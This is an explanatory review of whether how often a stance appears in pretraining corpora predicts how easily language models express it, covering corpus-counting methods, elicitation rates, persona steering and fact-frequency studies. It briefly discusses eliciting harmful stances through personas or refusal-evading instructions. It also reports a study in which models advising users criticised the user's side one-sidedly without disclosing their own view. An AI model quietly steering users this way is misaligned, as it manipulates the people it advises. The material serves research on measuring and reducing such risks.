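# Does the prevalence of a stance in pretraining data predict how easily it is elicited from a language model?

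## What does it mean for training data to predict a stance?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a collection of up to trillions of words that comes largely from the web. Besides textbooks and encyclopedia articles, the corpus contains pages that sell false cures, extremist manifestos and articles from state propaganda outlets. It might be easier to get a model to express a harmful position when more documents in the corpus express it. The ease might instead depend on how many documents contain rebuttals, or on later training that has little to do with the corpus.

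The answer affects how developers should filter training data. If the number of documents promoting a false cure matters, they should delete those documents. If the balance between promotion and rebuttal matters, pages that debunk the cure are worth keeping, and a filter that removes every page about the cure would remove them too.

### How a model comes to have a stance

Training runs in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the process. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, called the prompt or context, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training slightly raises the probability of the token that did come next. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the context and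 repeats the process.

A base model is a model that has only gone through pretraining. It continues documents, and it will act as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like the transcript of a conversation with one. Developers then apply post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this as giving the model dialogues and adjusting it so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. The model also learns to refuse some requests at this stage.

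The stages of training differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models whose training data is public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A further stage used 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another taught the models to handle long documents. In post-training, which came last, the models were trained first on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining text. Post-training data is meant to shape how the model answers people, so its size is a poor guide to its influence.

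A stance is a position for or against something. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) explains that researchers who build software to detect stances always tie the stance to a target, such as a policy or an idea, and label the text as in favour, against or neither. Tone doesn't reliably show which label is right. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy. The number of mentions doesn't reliably show stance either, since a page that debunks a cure can name it as often as an advertisement does.

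"Stance" means less when applied to a model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) put questions from American opinion surveys to nine models. It refers to the models' opinions only for brevity, and treats the models as reflecting the opinions of people involved in making them. A researcher can observe a model's elicitation rate for a stance, which is the share of sampled answers to a fixed set of prompts that express the stance.

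### The frequency-copying model

The simplest reason to expect a link is that a next-word predictor should reproduce the balance of its text. Let N(context) be the number of times a context occurs in the corpus, and N(stance, context) the number of times the text then goes on to express the stance. The prediction is

P(stance | context) = N(stance, context) / N(context)

Suppose a corpus contains 40,000 documents supporting the claim that a famous supplement cures arthritis and 90,000 opposing it, because the supplement's fame attracted debunkers. The corpus also contains 300 documents supporting the same claim about an obscure root extract and 150 opposing it. If the text relevant to the question "Does it work?" divides as the documents do, a base model's chance of giving a supporting answer is 40,000 / 130,000, or 31%, for the supplement and 300 / 450, or 67%, for the root extract. Someone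 who looked only at the number of supporting documents would expect support for the supplement to be far easier to elicit, but the ratio of supporting to opposing documents predicts that support for the root extract is easier.

Pretraining pushes a model towards these shares because of the way it scores errors. The penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. Each document on claim A can be treated as one such step, with a supporting or an opposing answer to predict. A model that gives the supporting answer a probability of 31% has an average penalty of 0.62. At 50% the average is 0.69. At 1% it rises to 1.42, because the model takes a heavy penalty on each of the 40,000 supporting documents. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) derives the general result that the penalty is lowest when the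 probabilities of the possible next words match their relative frequencies after that context. The result assumes a large enough network and long enough training, and the tests of the theory used small networks and simple stories.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested larger models. They gave four finished models continued pretraining, which is more next-word training on a chosen set of documents. For each of 1,000 invented people, the documents included two biographies that contradicted each other on one fact, such as the person's university. After training, the models gave the two versions almost equal probability on average, for instance 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL. A model that settled on one version at random for each person would also produce equal averages. There is better evidence that the models had usually learned both versions, because each version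 ranked among the model's top two predictions in roughly 75% to 90% of trials. However, the test used neutral facts at a one-to-one ratio, which is quite different from a harmful stance at 31%.

The formula is an idealisation. Most prompts never occur word for word in any corpus, so N(context) is zero and the model has to generalise from similar contexts in ways the formula does not specify. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that a base model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution exactly. The model's output probabilities may also not be proportional to frequencies in the training data. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the attention mechanism can magnify small differences in frequency, but it studies product and media recommendation, so the result is only suggestive for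 opinions.

The answer also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it samples them in proportion to their probabilities, a yes-or-no question about claim A yields "yes" 31% of the time. If it always picks the most likely token, the answer is always "no" for claim A and "yes" for claim B.

### A prompt selects a context

The support ratio fits a question about one claim. For an open question such as "What cures arthritis?", both remedies are possible answers in the same context, so N(context) is the same for both and only the numerators differ. If the answers in the corpus name remedies in proportion to the documents that support them, the model should recommend the supplement about 133 times as often as the root extract. The same formula therefore implies that the count matters for an open question and the ratio matters for a question about one claim, so part of the disagreement about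 which number matters comes from considering different prompts.

Context also includes style and setting. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, imagine a corpus made of Wikipedia and Reddit, and write the model's prediction as a weighted average over the two:

P(next word | prompt) = the sum over sources of P(next word | prompt, source) × P(source | prompt)

A few sentences that read like Reddit raise the weight on Reddit, and the model continues in that manner.

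For claim A, suppose 2,000 of the 130,000 documents come from a forum of supplement enthusiasts, and 1,800 of those support the claim. Support is then 90% on the forum and 30% everywhere else. A neutral question gives the forum a weight of 1.5%, its share of the documents, and the chance of a supporting answer is the same 31% as before. A prompt in the forum's slang might raise that weight to 80%, which makes the chance 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 78%. A stance that is uncommon in the corpus overall can therefore be the most likely continuation after some prompts, even though the corpus is unchanged.

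### Count, support ratio and coherence

Prevalence is the number of documents that support a stance, or their share of the whole corpus. The support ratio is the share of supporting documents among those that take a side. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, use both measures to study disputed health claims. The number of documents supporting a claim would be the same even if nobody had ever debunked it. The support ratio doesn't reflect how many documents discuss the claim, so two supporting documents and one opposing document give the same ratio as 2,000 and 1,000, even though three documents are hardly enough to teach a model anything.

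Neither number measures coherence, which is how far the texts supporting a stance state the same version of it and fit together. Suppose the 300 documents supporting claim B give ten incompatible accounts of what the root extract does, with 30 documents for each, while all 150 opposing documents give the same rebuttal. Support still totals 67%, but each account has a probability of only 7%, compared with 33% for the rebuttal. If the ten accounts differ from the first word, a model that always picks the most likely token will give the rebuttal.

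The coherence of training data may affect what a model learns, in addition to the frequency of each stance. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution exactly half the probability, with the other half spread over every error the generator could have produced. Krestnikov compared two kinds of error, keeping the counts and the ratio of correct to wrong solutions the same. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from half to differences in length. Smaller models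 showed no preference for the truth in either condition, and the correct answer was preferred over one false rule of a different design. The finding is therefore not a general law, but it is enough to justify treating coherence as separate from frequency.

### What "easily elicited" can mean

Saying that training data predicts a stance sometimes means that the model expresses the stance when asked neutrally, with no persona, argument or pressure in the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues measured this default stance by giving the model only the survey question. They measured steerability, how far the answers move when the prompt asks for a viewpoint, by adding a description of a group for the model to imitate.

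A leading question (or presuppositional prompt) such as "How does the supplement cure arthritis?" is a different test because it takes the disputed claim for granted. People who reject a claim rarely ask how it works, so the text that follows such questions probably leans towards support, and a model that copies frequencies will lean the same way.

A stance can also be elicited under pressure, through requests for a persona, arguments that a user repeats over many turns, or instructions written to get around refusals. A model that passes the neutral test can still fail under pressure. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes this point about behaviour in general, noting that a trait may score low under the default assistant prompt and high when the prompt asks for it outright.

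The weighted average above suggests that training data should relate differently to each of these. When the question is neutral, every source contributes, so the overall support ratio should matter. When the prompt nearly names the source, the other sources, including rebuttals, drop out of the average. The answer then depends on whether the model saw enough of that source to learn it, so the amount of text from that source should matter more than the ratio. A study of default answers and a study of jailbreaks could therefore both be right even if they reach opposite conclusions about prevalence.

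### Rival expectations

The argument that prevalence matters comes from how models learn facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model might likewise fail to express a stance it has barely encountered, whatever the ratio of supporting to opposing documents, and 300 documents among trillions of words may be too few. The cleanest test is to double both the supporting and the opposing documents. The frequency formula predicts no change in the elicitation rate for a pointed question, so a rise would show that quantity matters apart from the ratio.

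To test the effect of balance, a researcher could keep the 40,000 documents that support claim A and add another 90,000 against it. This would lower the support ratio from 31% to 18% without changing the number of supporting documents, so a fall in the elicitation rate would be evidence that balance matters. To test coherence, the researcher would hold both the count and the ratio fixed and rewrite the supporting documents to be consistent with one another.

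All of these tests require control over the corpus. Comparing claims as they already appear on the web is easier but much less conclusive, because both believers and debunkers write about famous claims, and famous claims differ from obscure ones in many other ways.

Post-training may also erase the link. Kalai and colleagues note that base models can replicate errors in their training text, and that post-training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards. Santurkar and colleagues found that one model tuned with reinforcement learning gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is unlikely to reflect the balance of opinion in its training text.

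If post-training erased the link between a stance's prevalence in the corpus and a model's answers, the base model's answers would follow the corpus, but those of the assistant built from it would not. The comparison has to include leading questions and personas as well as neutral questions. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining. If they are right, the link could disappear from default answers but return when a prompt elicits a different character.

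## How are prevalence and ease of elicitation measured?

To test whether a corpus predicts a model's answers, researchers need one number for the text and another for the model. Both are estimates, and errors in either one weaken the correlation between them. If reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of corpus measure × reliability of model measure)

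If the measures of prevalence and ease of elicitation each have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.48. A weak observed correlation may therefore reflect poor measurement rather than a weak relationship.

### Searching for a claim by keyword

A study of one narrow claim can start with a search index. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools to count and search text, and used them to analyse ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. Their search tool stores a list of the documents containing each word, so a query for two words returns the documents on both lists.

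*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts phrases of any length. It stores every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the software only has to find the first and last to count them. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) can search 45.6 terabytes of text for exact matches.

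These tools find words rather than stances, so researchers have to add a labelling step. Jia and colleagues did this for 12 disputed health claims, turning each claim into a pair of keywords such as "vaccines" and "autism". Their method had four steps:

1. Find all the documents that contain both keywords. Call their number N_total.
2. Scan these documents and keep up to 100 in which the keywords appear within 200 characters of each other. This step is needed because the two words often appear on the same page by coincidence. The share of scanned documents that pass is ρ_close.
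3. Have GPT-4o label each of these documents as supporting the claim, opposing it or unknown.
4. Calculate the support ratio and scale the count up to the whole corpus:

support ratio = n_support / (n_support + n_against)

N_support = n_support / (n_support + n_against + n_unknown) × ρ_close × N_total

Suppose 200,000 documents contain both keywords, and a researcher scans 400 of them to find 100 that pass the distance test. GPT-4o labels 24 of these as supporting, 36 as opposing and 40 as unknown. The support ratio is 24/60, or 40%, and the estimated number of supporting documents is 0.24 × 0.25 × 200,000 = 12,000. Because only 60 documents take a side, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 28% to 52%, so a ten-point difference between the measured ratios of two claims may be only sampling error.

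A high support ratio can also be based on very few documents. In C4, a web corpus of 365 million documents, Jia and colleagues put the support ratio for magnet therapy as a treatment for arthritis at 95%, but estimated that only about 45 documents supported it.

### Classifying a random sample

Keyword searches work well for claims with distinctive vocabulary, but people can express support for a stricter migration policy in too many ways for a keyword search to capture. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) instead drew random samples from several corpora and classified every sampled document.

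They used reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the corpus. To draw 200,000 documents, the software keeps the first 200,000 it meets. After that it keeps the k-th document with probability 200,000/k, and each newcomer replaces a random document in the sample. By the end, every document has had the same chance of selection. Two language models then sorted the sample into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents, and another model labelled stances on eight policy issues. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the balance score is

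balance = (S − O) / (S + O)

The balance score runs from −1, when every document that takes a side opposes the policy, to +1, when they all support it. It equals 2R − 1, where R is the support ratio, so the two measures contain the same information. The famous supplement in the earlier example has a support ratio of 31%, which gives a balance of −0.38.

If k of n randomly sampled documents support a stance and the corpus holds N documents, an estimated (k/n) × N documents in the corpus support it. For example, 150 supporting documents in a sample of 200,000 imply about 750,000 in a corpus of a billion. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 630,000 to 870,000.

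A random sample is nearly useless for measuring the prevalence of obscure claims. Only 450 documents expressed a stance on the root extract. If the corpus held a billion documents, a sample of 200,000 would contain 0.09 of them on average, whereas a keyword search would find every one that contained the search terms.

Stance labels are uncertain partly because people disagree about them. Two annotators labelled 200 documents for Ceron and colleagues, and their average agreement was about 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy.

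A classifier can also miss more documents on one side than on the other. On news articles, the classifier for political leaning identified 59% of left-leaning documents and 75% of right-leaning ones. In a corpus with 100 of each, it would find 59 left-leaning and 75 right-leaning documents, so the measured balance would be −0.12 instead of 0. On web documents it identified 81% and 89%, so the distortion was smaller but in the same direction.

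### Why rare content is hard to count

Classification errors distort prevalence estimates most when the content is rare. Suppose 200 documents in a sample of 200,000 are extremist. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 180 extremist documents and 1,998 others. About 92% of the flagged documents would be errors, and a researcher who reported the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate it about elevenfold.

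A researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Recall is the share of extremist documents that the classifier catches. In the example, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If the researcher mistakenly put that rate at 1.05%, the estimate would fall to 0.04%, and at 1.1% it would be negative.

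Checking the flagged documents again works better. If a second classifier keeps 90% of the true cases and rejects 95% of the errors, 162 extremist documents and about 100 errors remain. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic when both are language models given the same definition.

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) applied this kind of double check to 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. Llama 3.3 70B, given three definitions of extremism together, flagged 1,262 documents, of which GPT-4o mini upheld only 280. Gemma 4 31B flagged 390, of which GPT-4o mini upheld 217. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 texts that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had upheld. Ten contained extremist narratives, six were hate speech without such narratives, four were news articles, and one opposed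 extremism.

Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound because they had no practical way to count the extremist documents that the first model missed. However, documents that both models wrongly classified as extremist raise the count, so the number of upheld documents is not by itself a lower bound on extremist text.

### What a count leaves out

Even with perfect labels, measuring a model's exposure to a stance requires deciding how to count duplicates. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a corpus of roughly a trillion tokens, were duplicates. Training uses every copy, so a measure of exposure should include them. But a thousand copies of one advertisement contain only one wording and one argument. Jia and colleagues, who also found many duplicates, suggest that counts of unique documents might correlate better with models' knowledge.

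Developers may also train on some sources more than once. The Pile, another public corpus, deliberately includes extra copies of certain sources. Suppose a model is trained once on 400 forum posts that support a claim and four times on 100 encyclopedia articles that oppose it. Counting each document once gives a support ratio of 80%, but counting repeats gives 400 texts on each side, a ratio of 50%. Researchers can account for this by sampling each source in proportion to its share of training. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) similarly matched the mix of sources in its sample to the proportions used in Dolma.

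Giving each document one label is crude when a page quotes a false claim at length before rebutting it. The model is trained to predict the quotation as well as the rebuttal, so a page labelled "against" can still teach it how to state the claim. Coded language causes a different error, because a keyword search would miss it unless the researcher already knew the code. Nikolaev and Mattheis, for example, describe their extremist texts as a mixture of hateful and coded language.

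### Measuring how often a model expresses a stance

The basic measure of ease of elicitation is the probability that a prompt produces the stance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability and estimates it by sampling many answers. Averaging it over a set of prompts gives the elicitation rate. The same rate can reflect different risks, since 1% could mean that every prompt produces the stance 1% of the time, or that one prompt in a hundred always produces it and the others never do.

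Wording affects a model's answer, so careful researchers ask each question in many ways. Ceron and colleagues took 239 policy statements from voting advice websites and used six versions of each, including a negation and a reversal of meaning. They combined each version with 12 sets of instructions and sampled each combination 30 times, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. Without the negated versions, a model that agrees with everything would appear to support every policy.

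An average near the middle is still ambiguous. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models on a political questionnaire under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings. They split the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between prompts

Models with the same elicitation rate can differ in how much their answers depend on wording. If one model answers "yes" half the time to every prompt, and another always answers "yes" to half the prompts and "no" to the rest, both have a rate of 50%. All of the variance is within prompts for the first model and between prompts for the second. Debevc and colleagues warn that scores near the centre in the smallest models may reflect weak responses to the content rather than moderate views.

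*Clash of Languages* (2026) found that, in open-ended answers, the language of the prompt accounted for five times as much of the structured variation as the choice of model. Researchers who count stances in an English corpus should therefore be cautious about comparing those counts with answers in other languages.

Jia and colleagues measured how a presupposition in the prompt affects answers by asking both "Is there any evidence that X causes Y?" and "How does X cause Y?" One author labelled each answer as a denial, neutral or supportive. The share of supportive answers from general-purpose models was 10% for the first question and 31% for the second. Some answers were hard to label because the model explained how a treatment might work before mentioning the lack of evidence.

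*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models pairs of political questions that differed only in terms loaded towards opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers within a pair differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, towards the side that the wording suggested. Questions with opposing premises produced a gap of 1.14 points, although some of it may reflect agreement with the premise rather than a change of view on the policy.

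The way refusals are counted can greatly change the result. If 1,000 answers contain 60 in support, 40 against and 900 refusals, the elicitation rate is 6%, but support among the usable answers is 60%. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) excluded refusals rather than counting them as neutral. This is sensible for measuring political direction, but when the stance is harmful, refusals are part of the outcome. Refusals may also be more common for some prompts than others. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got usable ratings from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on only 59% of prompts that described the user, and the model failed to answer more often when the user was described as conservative.

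### Probabilities and rare answers

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can avoid repeated sampling. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two answers by their log-odds, log P(A) − log P(B). This measure can detect changes that leave the most likely answer the same. If the probability of a harmful "yes" rises from 1% to 5%, the log-odds rise from −4.6 to −2.9, but the most likely answer is still "no".

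This method can mislead because the probability of the first token may not match the answer the model goes on to write. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that such mismatches are common in models trained to follow instructions. The method is also hard to apply to a stance that a model could express in thousands of ways, because the probability of one sentence leaves out all the others.

Estimating how often a model gives a rare answer requires either many samples or a forecast. If 100 samples contain no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Jones and colleagues used a small set of prompts to forecast the highest probability that any prompt in a larger set of the same kind would elicit a harmful answer. They took the ten highest elicitation probabilities p in the small set, converted each to −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line between these scores and the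 logarithm of the fraction of prompts that scored at least as high. They then extended the line to the larger set.

When researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely, but too coarse to rank two stances when one is only twice as easy to elicit as the other. The misuse tests also concerned instructions for making dangerous substances rather than stances.

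*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling instead. It creates an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each such answer is a thousandth as likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.02%. This could help compare stances that post-training has made rare but not removed.

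### Why multiple-choice and written answers disagree

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but people usually ask models for written answers. In seven models with downloadable weights, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between answers in the two formats. The answers fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of matched cases.

A forced choice removes the option of taking no position, so it can show differences between models that their written replies don't. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions. On the policy questions, Muse Glimmer 30B and Claude Sonnet 5 each reached no verdict in about 88% of their written replies to users. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%.

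The format can also create an apparent stance. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options, and that correcting for this moves the answers towards an even split. But the direction of the distortion is not settled. *GYROval* (2026) cites that finding alongside other research in which models showed stronger cultural leanings when they could answer freely.

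Writing before choosing can change the choice as well. Debevc and colleagues found that political scores shifted systematically when models wrote free text first.

Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three language models to judge written answers as for, neutral or against. Pairs of judges agreed on 70% to 78% of the answers from downloadable models, but only 40% to 58% of those from three closed models. In a sample of 200 answers from the downloadable models, the judges' median rating fell on the same side as the human consensus for 80.5%. With errors of this size, the correlation between formats can't be perfect even if the model's stance is perfectly stable.

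### Does a default stance predict what a prompt can elicit?

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and six models built on Llama 2. They measured each model's default stance with multiple-choice survey questions. They then asked the model to write statements as a person with a given stance, sometimes adding a demographic trait such as "politically liberal". They used GPT-4 to classify which side each statement supported, and the steerability score was the share of statements that matched the requested stance.

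Models were easier to steer towards the side they had chosen in the survey only 51.5% of the time, about what chance would give. Default answers explained 1.8% of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018), but the models complied so often that there was little variation to explain. When the persona had no demographic trait, average scores ranged from 84% on gender to 92% on politics. The result shows that the models could usually argue for a stance they didn't choose by default, but it is weaker evidence about stances that are hard to elicit.

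Later work confirms that personas can outweigh a model's defaults. Bućan and colleagues gave seven leading models 12 political personas and collected 63,700 answers. The personas explained about 88% of the variance on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while differences between models explained less than 3%. These shares depend partly on the design, since they chose personas that spanned the political range. They point out that an earlier audit, which kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire, attributed over 90% of the variance to the model.

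The link between defaults and steerability depends on how steerability is measured. For example, a model might start at 70 on a scale from 0 (right) to 100 (left), then move to 95 with a left-wing persona and to 15 with a right-wing one. It is more steerable to the right if measured by distance moved (55 points versus 25), but more steerable to the left if measured by how close it ends to the target extreme (5 points away versus 15). *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the limiting case, in which a model already near one end of a scale has little room to move further that way.

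A base model's persona effects do, however, help predict those of the assistant built from it. Zhou and colleagues measured these effects in seven pairs of small models, each consisting of a base model and its post-trained version. Predicting the post-trained model's effects by multiplying the base model's effects by a single number gave 62% to 79% less squared error than predicting no effect. Using a different model's effects gave a median reduction of 47%, so researchers should measure persona effects in the assistant's own base model rather than borrow them from another.

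Arguments in the prompt can also move models away from their defaults. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) asked four models about 62 political propositions, with and without an argument for or against. On a scale from −2 to 2, Mistral's average answer was −0.28 with no argument, 0.79 with a supporting one and −0.58 with an opposing one. But supporting arguments hardly changed DeepSeek-R1's average, and Llama 3.2 became slightly more favourable when the prompt contained an opposing argument. Kaur tried only a few prompt variations, and asking for the "correct opinion" may have encouraged the models to take sides.

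Advice is a case where the default does matter. After the forced choice, Pradhan and colleagues asked each model to argue for a given side, to help a user think through someone else's decision, and to advise a user facing the decision. In the latter two cases the user leaned towards one side. Judges scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores favouring the side the model had picked. If a is the score when the prompt favours that side and b the score when it favours the other, then

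influence of the model's position = (a + b) / 2

influence of the prompt = (a − b) / 2

Scores of 3 and 1 give 2 for the model's position and 1 for the prompt, so users on both sides received advice favouring the model's pick. When asked to argue for a side, all six models followed the prompt almost completely, with an average prompt influence of 3.87 out of 4, which fits the 2024 result. But when models helped users think a question through, their own positions showed. Replies criticised the user's side one-sidedly in 46% of cases if the model had picked the other side, and in 16% if it had picked the same one. In 85% of the critical replies to questions about someone else's decision, the model didn't disclose its own view.

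Pradhan and colleagues then altered the internal activity that tracked each model's position in the three models with downloadable weights. The advice reversed in two of them, which is evidence that the position helped cause the advice. A corpus study that measures only forced-choice answers could therefore provide evidence about the advice people receive, but little about what a persona can elicit.

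## Do models know more about what they have read more often?

The method of comparing document counts with a model's answers comes from research on facts, which are easier to study than stances because researchers can check whether the answers are right. Frequency does predict what models know, but how well depends on the size of the model and the rarity of the fact. If it didn't predict knowledge, there would be little reason to expect it to predict the opinions models express.

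### From multiplication to trivia

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appeared in the Pile and gave arithmetic questions to three models that had learned from it. Each question combined a number below 100 with a number from 1 to 50. They then compared the most common first numbers with the least common:

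performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B, the largest of the three models, got 36% of the multiplication questions right, with a performance gap of 78 points. Its accuracy differed by more than 20 points between questions about 24 and 23. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data. On addition, the model got 88% right, which left less room for accuracy to vary, and the gap was 17 points.

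Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim. Numbers such as 10 and 20 are common in text and also easy to multiply, so models could do better on them even if frequency had no effect. Current models have little trouble with two-digit multiplication, so the study matters today mainly for its method.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, applied the same idea to trivia. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Software matched names to entries in a database, so different names for the same person or place counted together. They read a sample of 300 matching documents, of which 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

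BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), got 25% of questions right when its pretraining data contained about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. Counting documents that mentioned only Dante or only Florence, rather than both, predicted accuracy less well. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, neither count correlated with accuracy.

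Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are harder. They looked at people who had answered a similar set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models given the right paragraph showed roughly the same trend, so the questions about rare facts were not harder to understand.

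Kandpal and colleagues also tested causation. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then chose 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document relevant to them, which removed about 30% of the corpus. A second model, trained on what remained, did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus. It did only slightly worse on questions that had few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either. This is good evidence that models learn common facts from these documents. But the experiment removed all the relevant documents, so it doesn't show what would happen if only half were removed.

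### What a tenfold rise in documents buys

Between 10 and 10,000 documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points over three tenfold increases. An approximate formula for that range is

accuracy ≈ 15% + 10 points × log₁₀(number of relevant documents)

Going from 10 documents to 100 raises accuracy from 25% to 35%. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 also adds 10 points, but takes 9,000 more documents instead of 90. Doubling the number of documents adds 3 points regardless of the starting number.

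The formula implies that partial filtering does little. Deleting 90% of the 10,000 documents about a fact would lower accuracy only from 55% to 45%. If stances behaved the same way, a developer would have to delete nearly every document supporting a false cure to make much difference. This is an extrapolation, because the formula is based on comparisons between different questions, not on removing documents about a single fact. The line also has to flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

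Switching to another corpus may not help much with rare facts, because a fact that is rare in one large collection of English text is usually rare in the others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.97.

### Larger models learn rarer things

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order and saved copies throughout training to see when the effect of frequency appeared. They repeated the multiplication test with four worked examples in the prompt. For the model with 12 billion parameters, the performance gap between frequent and rare numbers grew from 13 points early in training to 76 at the end. For a model with 160 million parameters, it grew only from 3 points to 9.

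Models with under a billion parameters could hardly do the arithmetic at all, which left little room for a gap between rare and common numbers. The small model's small gap therefore doesn't mean that it had learned both equally well. In the largest model, at least, the effect looks more gradual than the sudden change that Biderman and colleagues describe after 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The gap had been climbing steadily and had already reached 47 points by then.

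Jia and colleagues also tested models on the abbreviations that doctors use in clinical notes. Their main test had 147 pairs of an abbreviation and its meaning. A model read a snippet from a real note and had to say what the abbreviation stood for. To estimate frequency, they adapted the method they had used for health claims. GPT-4o checked whether sampled pages used the abbreviation in the medical sense, since "CA" on a page about cancer may mean California.

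Across four models and three corpora, the rank correlation between estimated frequency and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72. Without the GPT-4o check, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.66. Studies of stances that use raw keyword counts will probably understate the relationship too.

The correlations were no stronger for a model's own training corpus. LLaMA 7B was trained on RedPajama, but its accuracy correlated at 0.56 with frequency in RedPajama and 0.64 with frequency in Dolma. The RedPajama estimates were rougher, and the corpora draw on similar web text. A correlation with one corpus is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from that corpus in particular.

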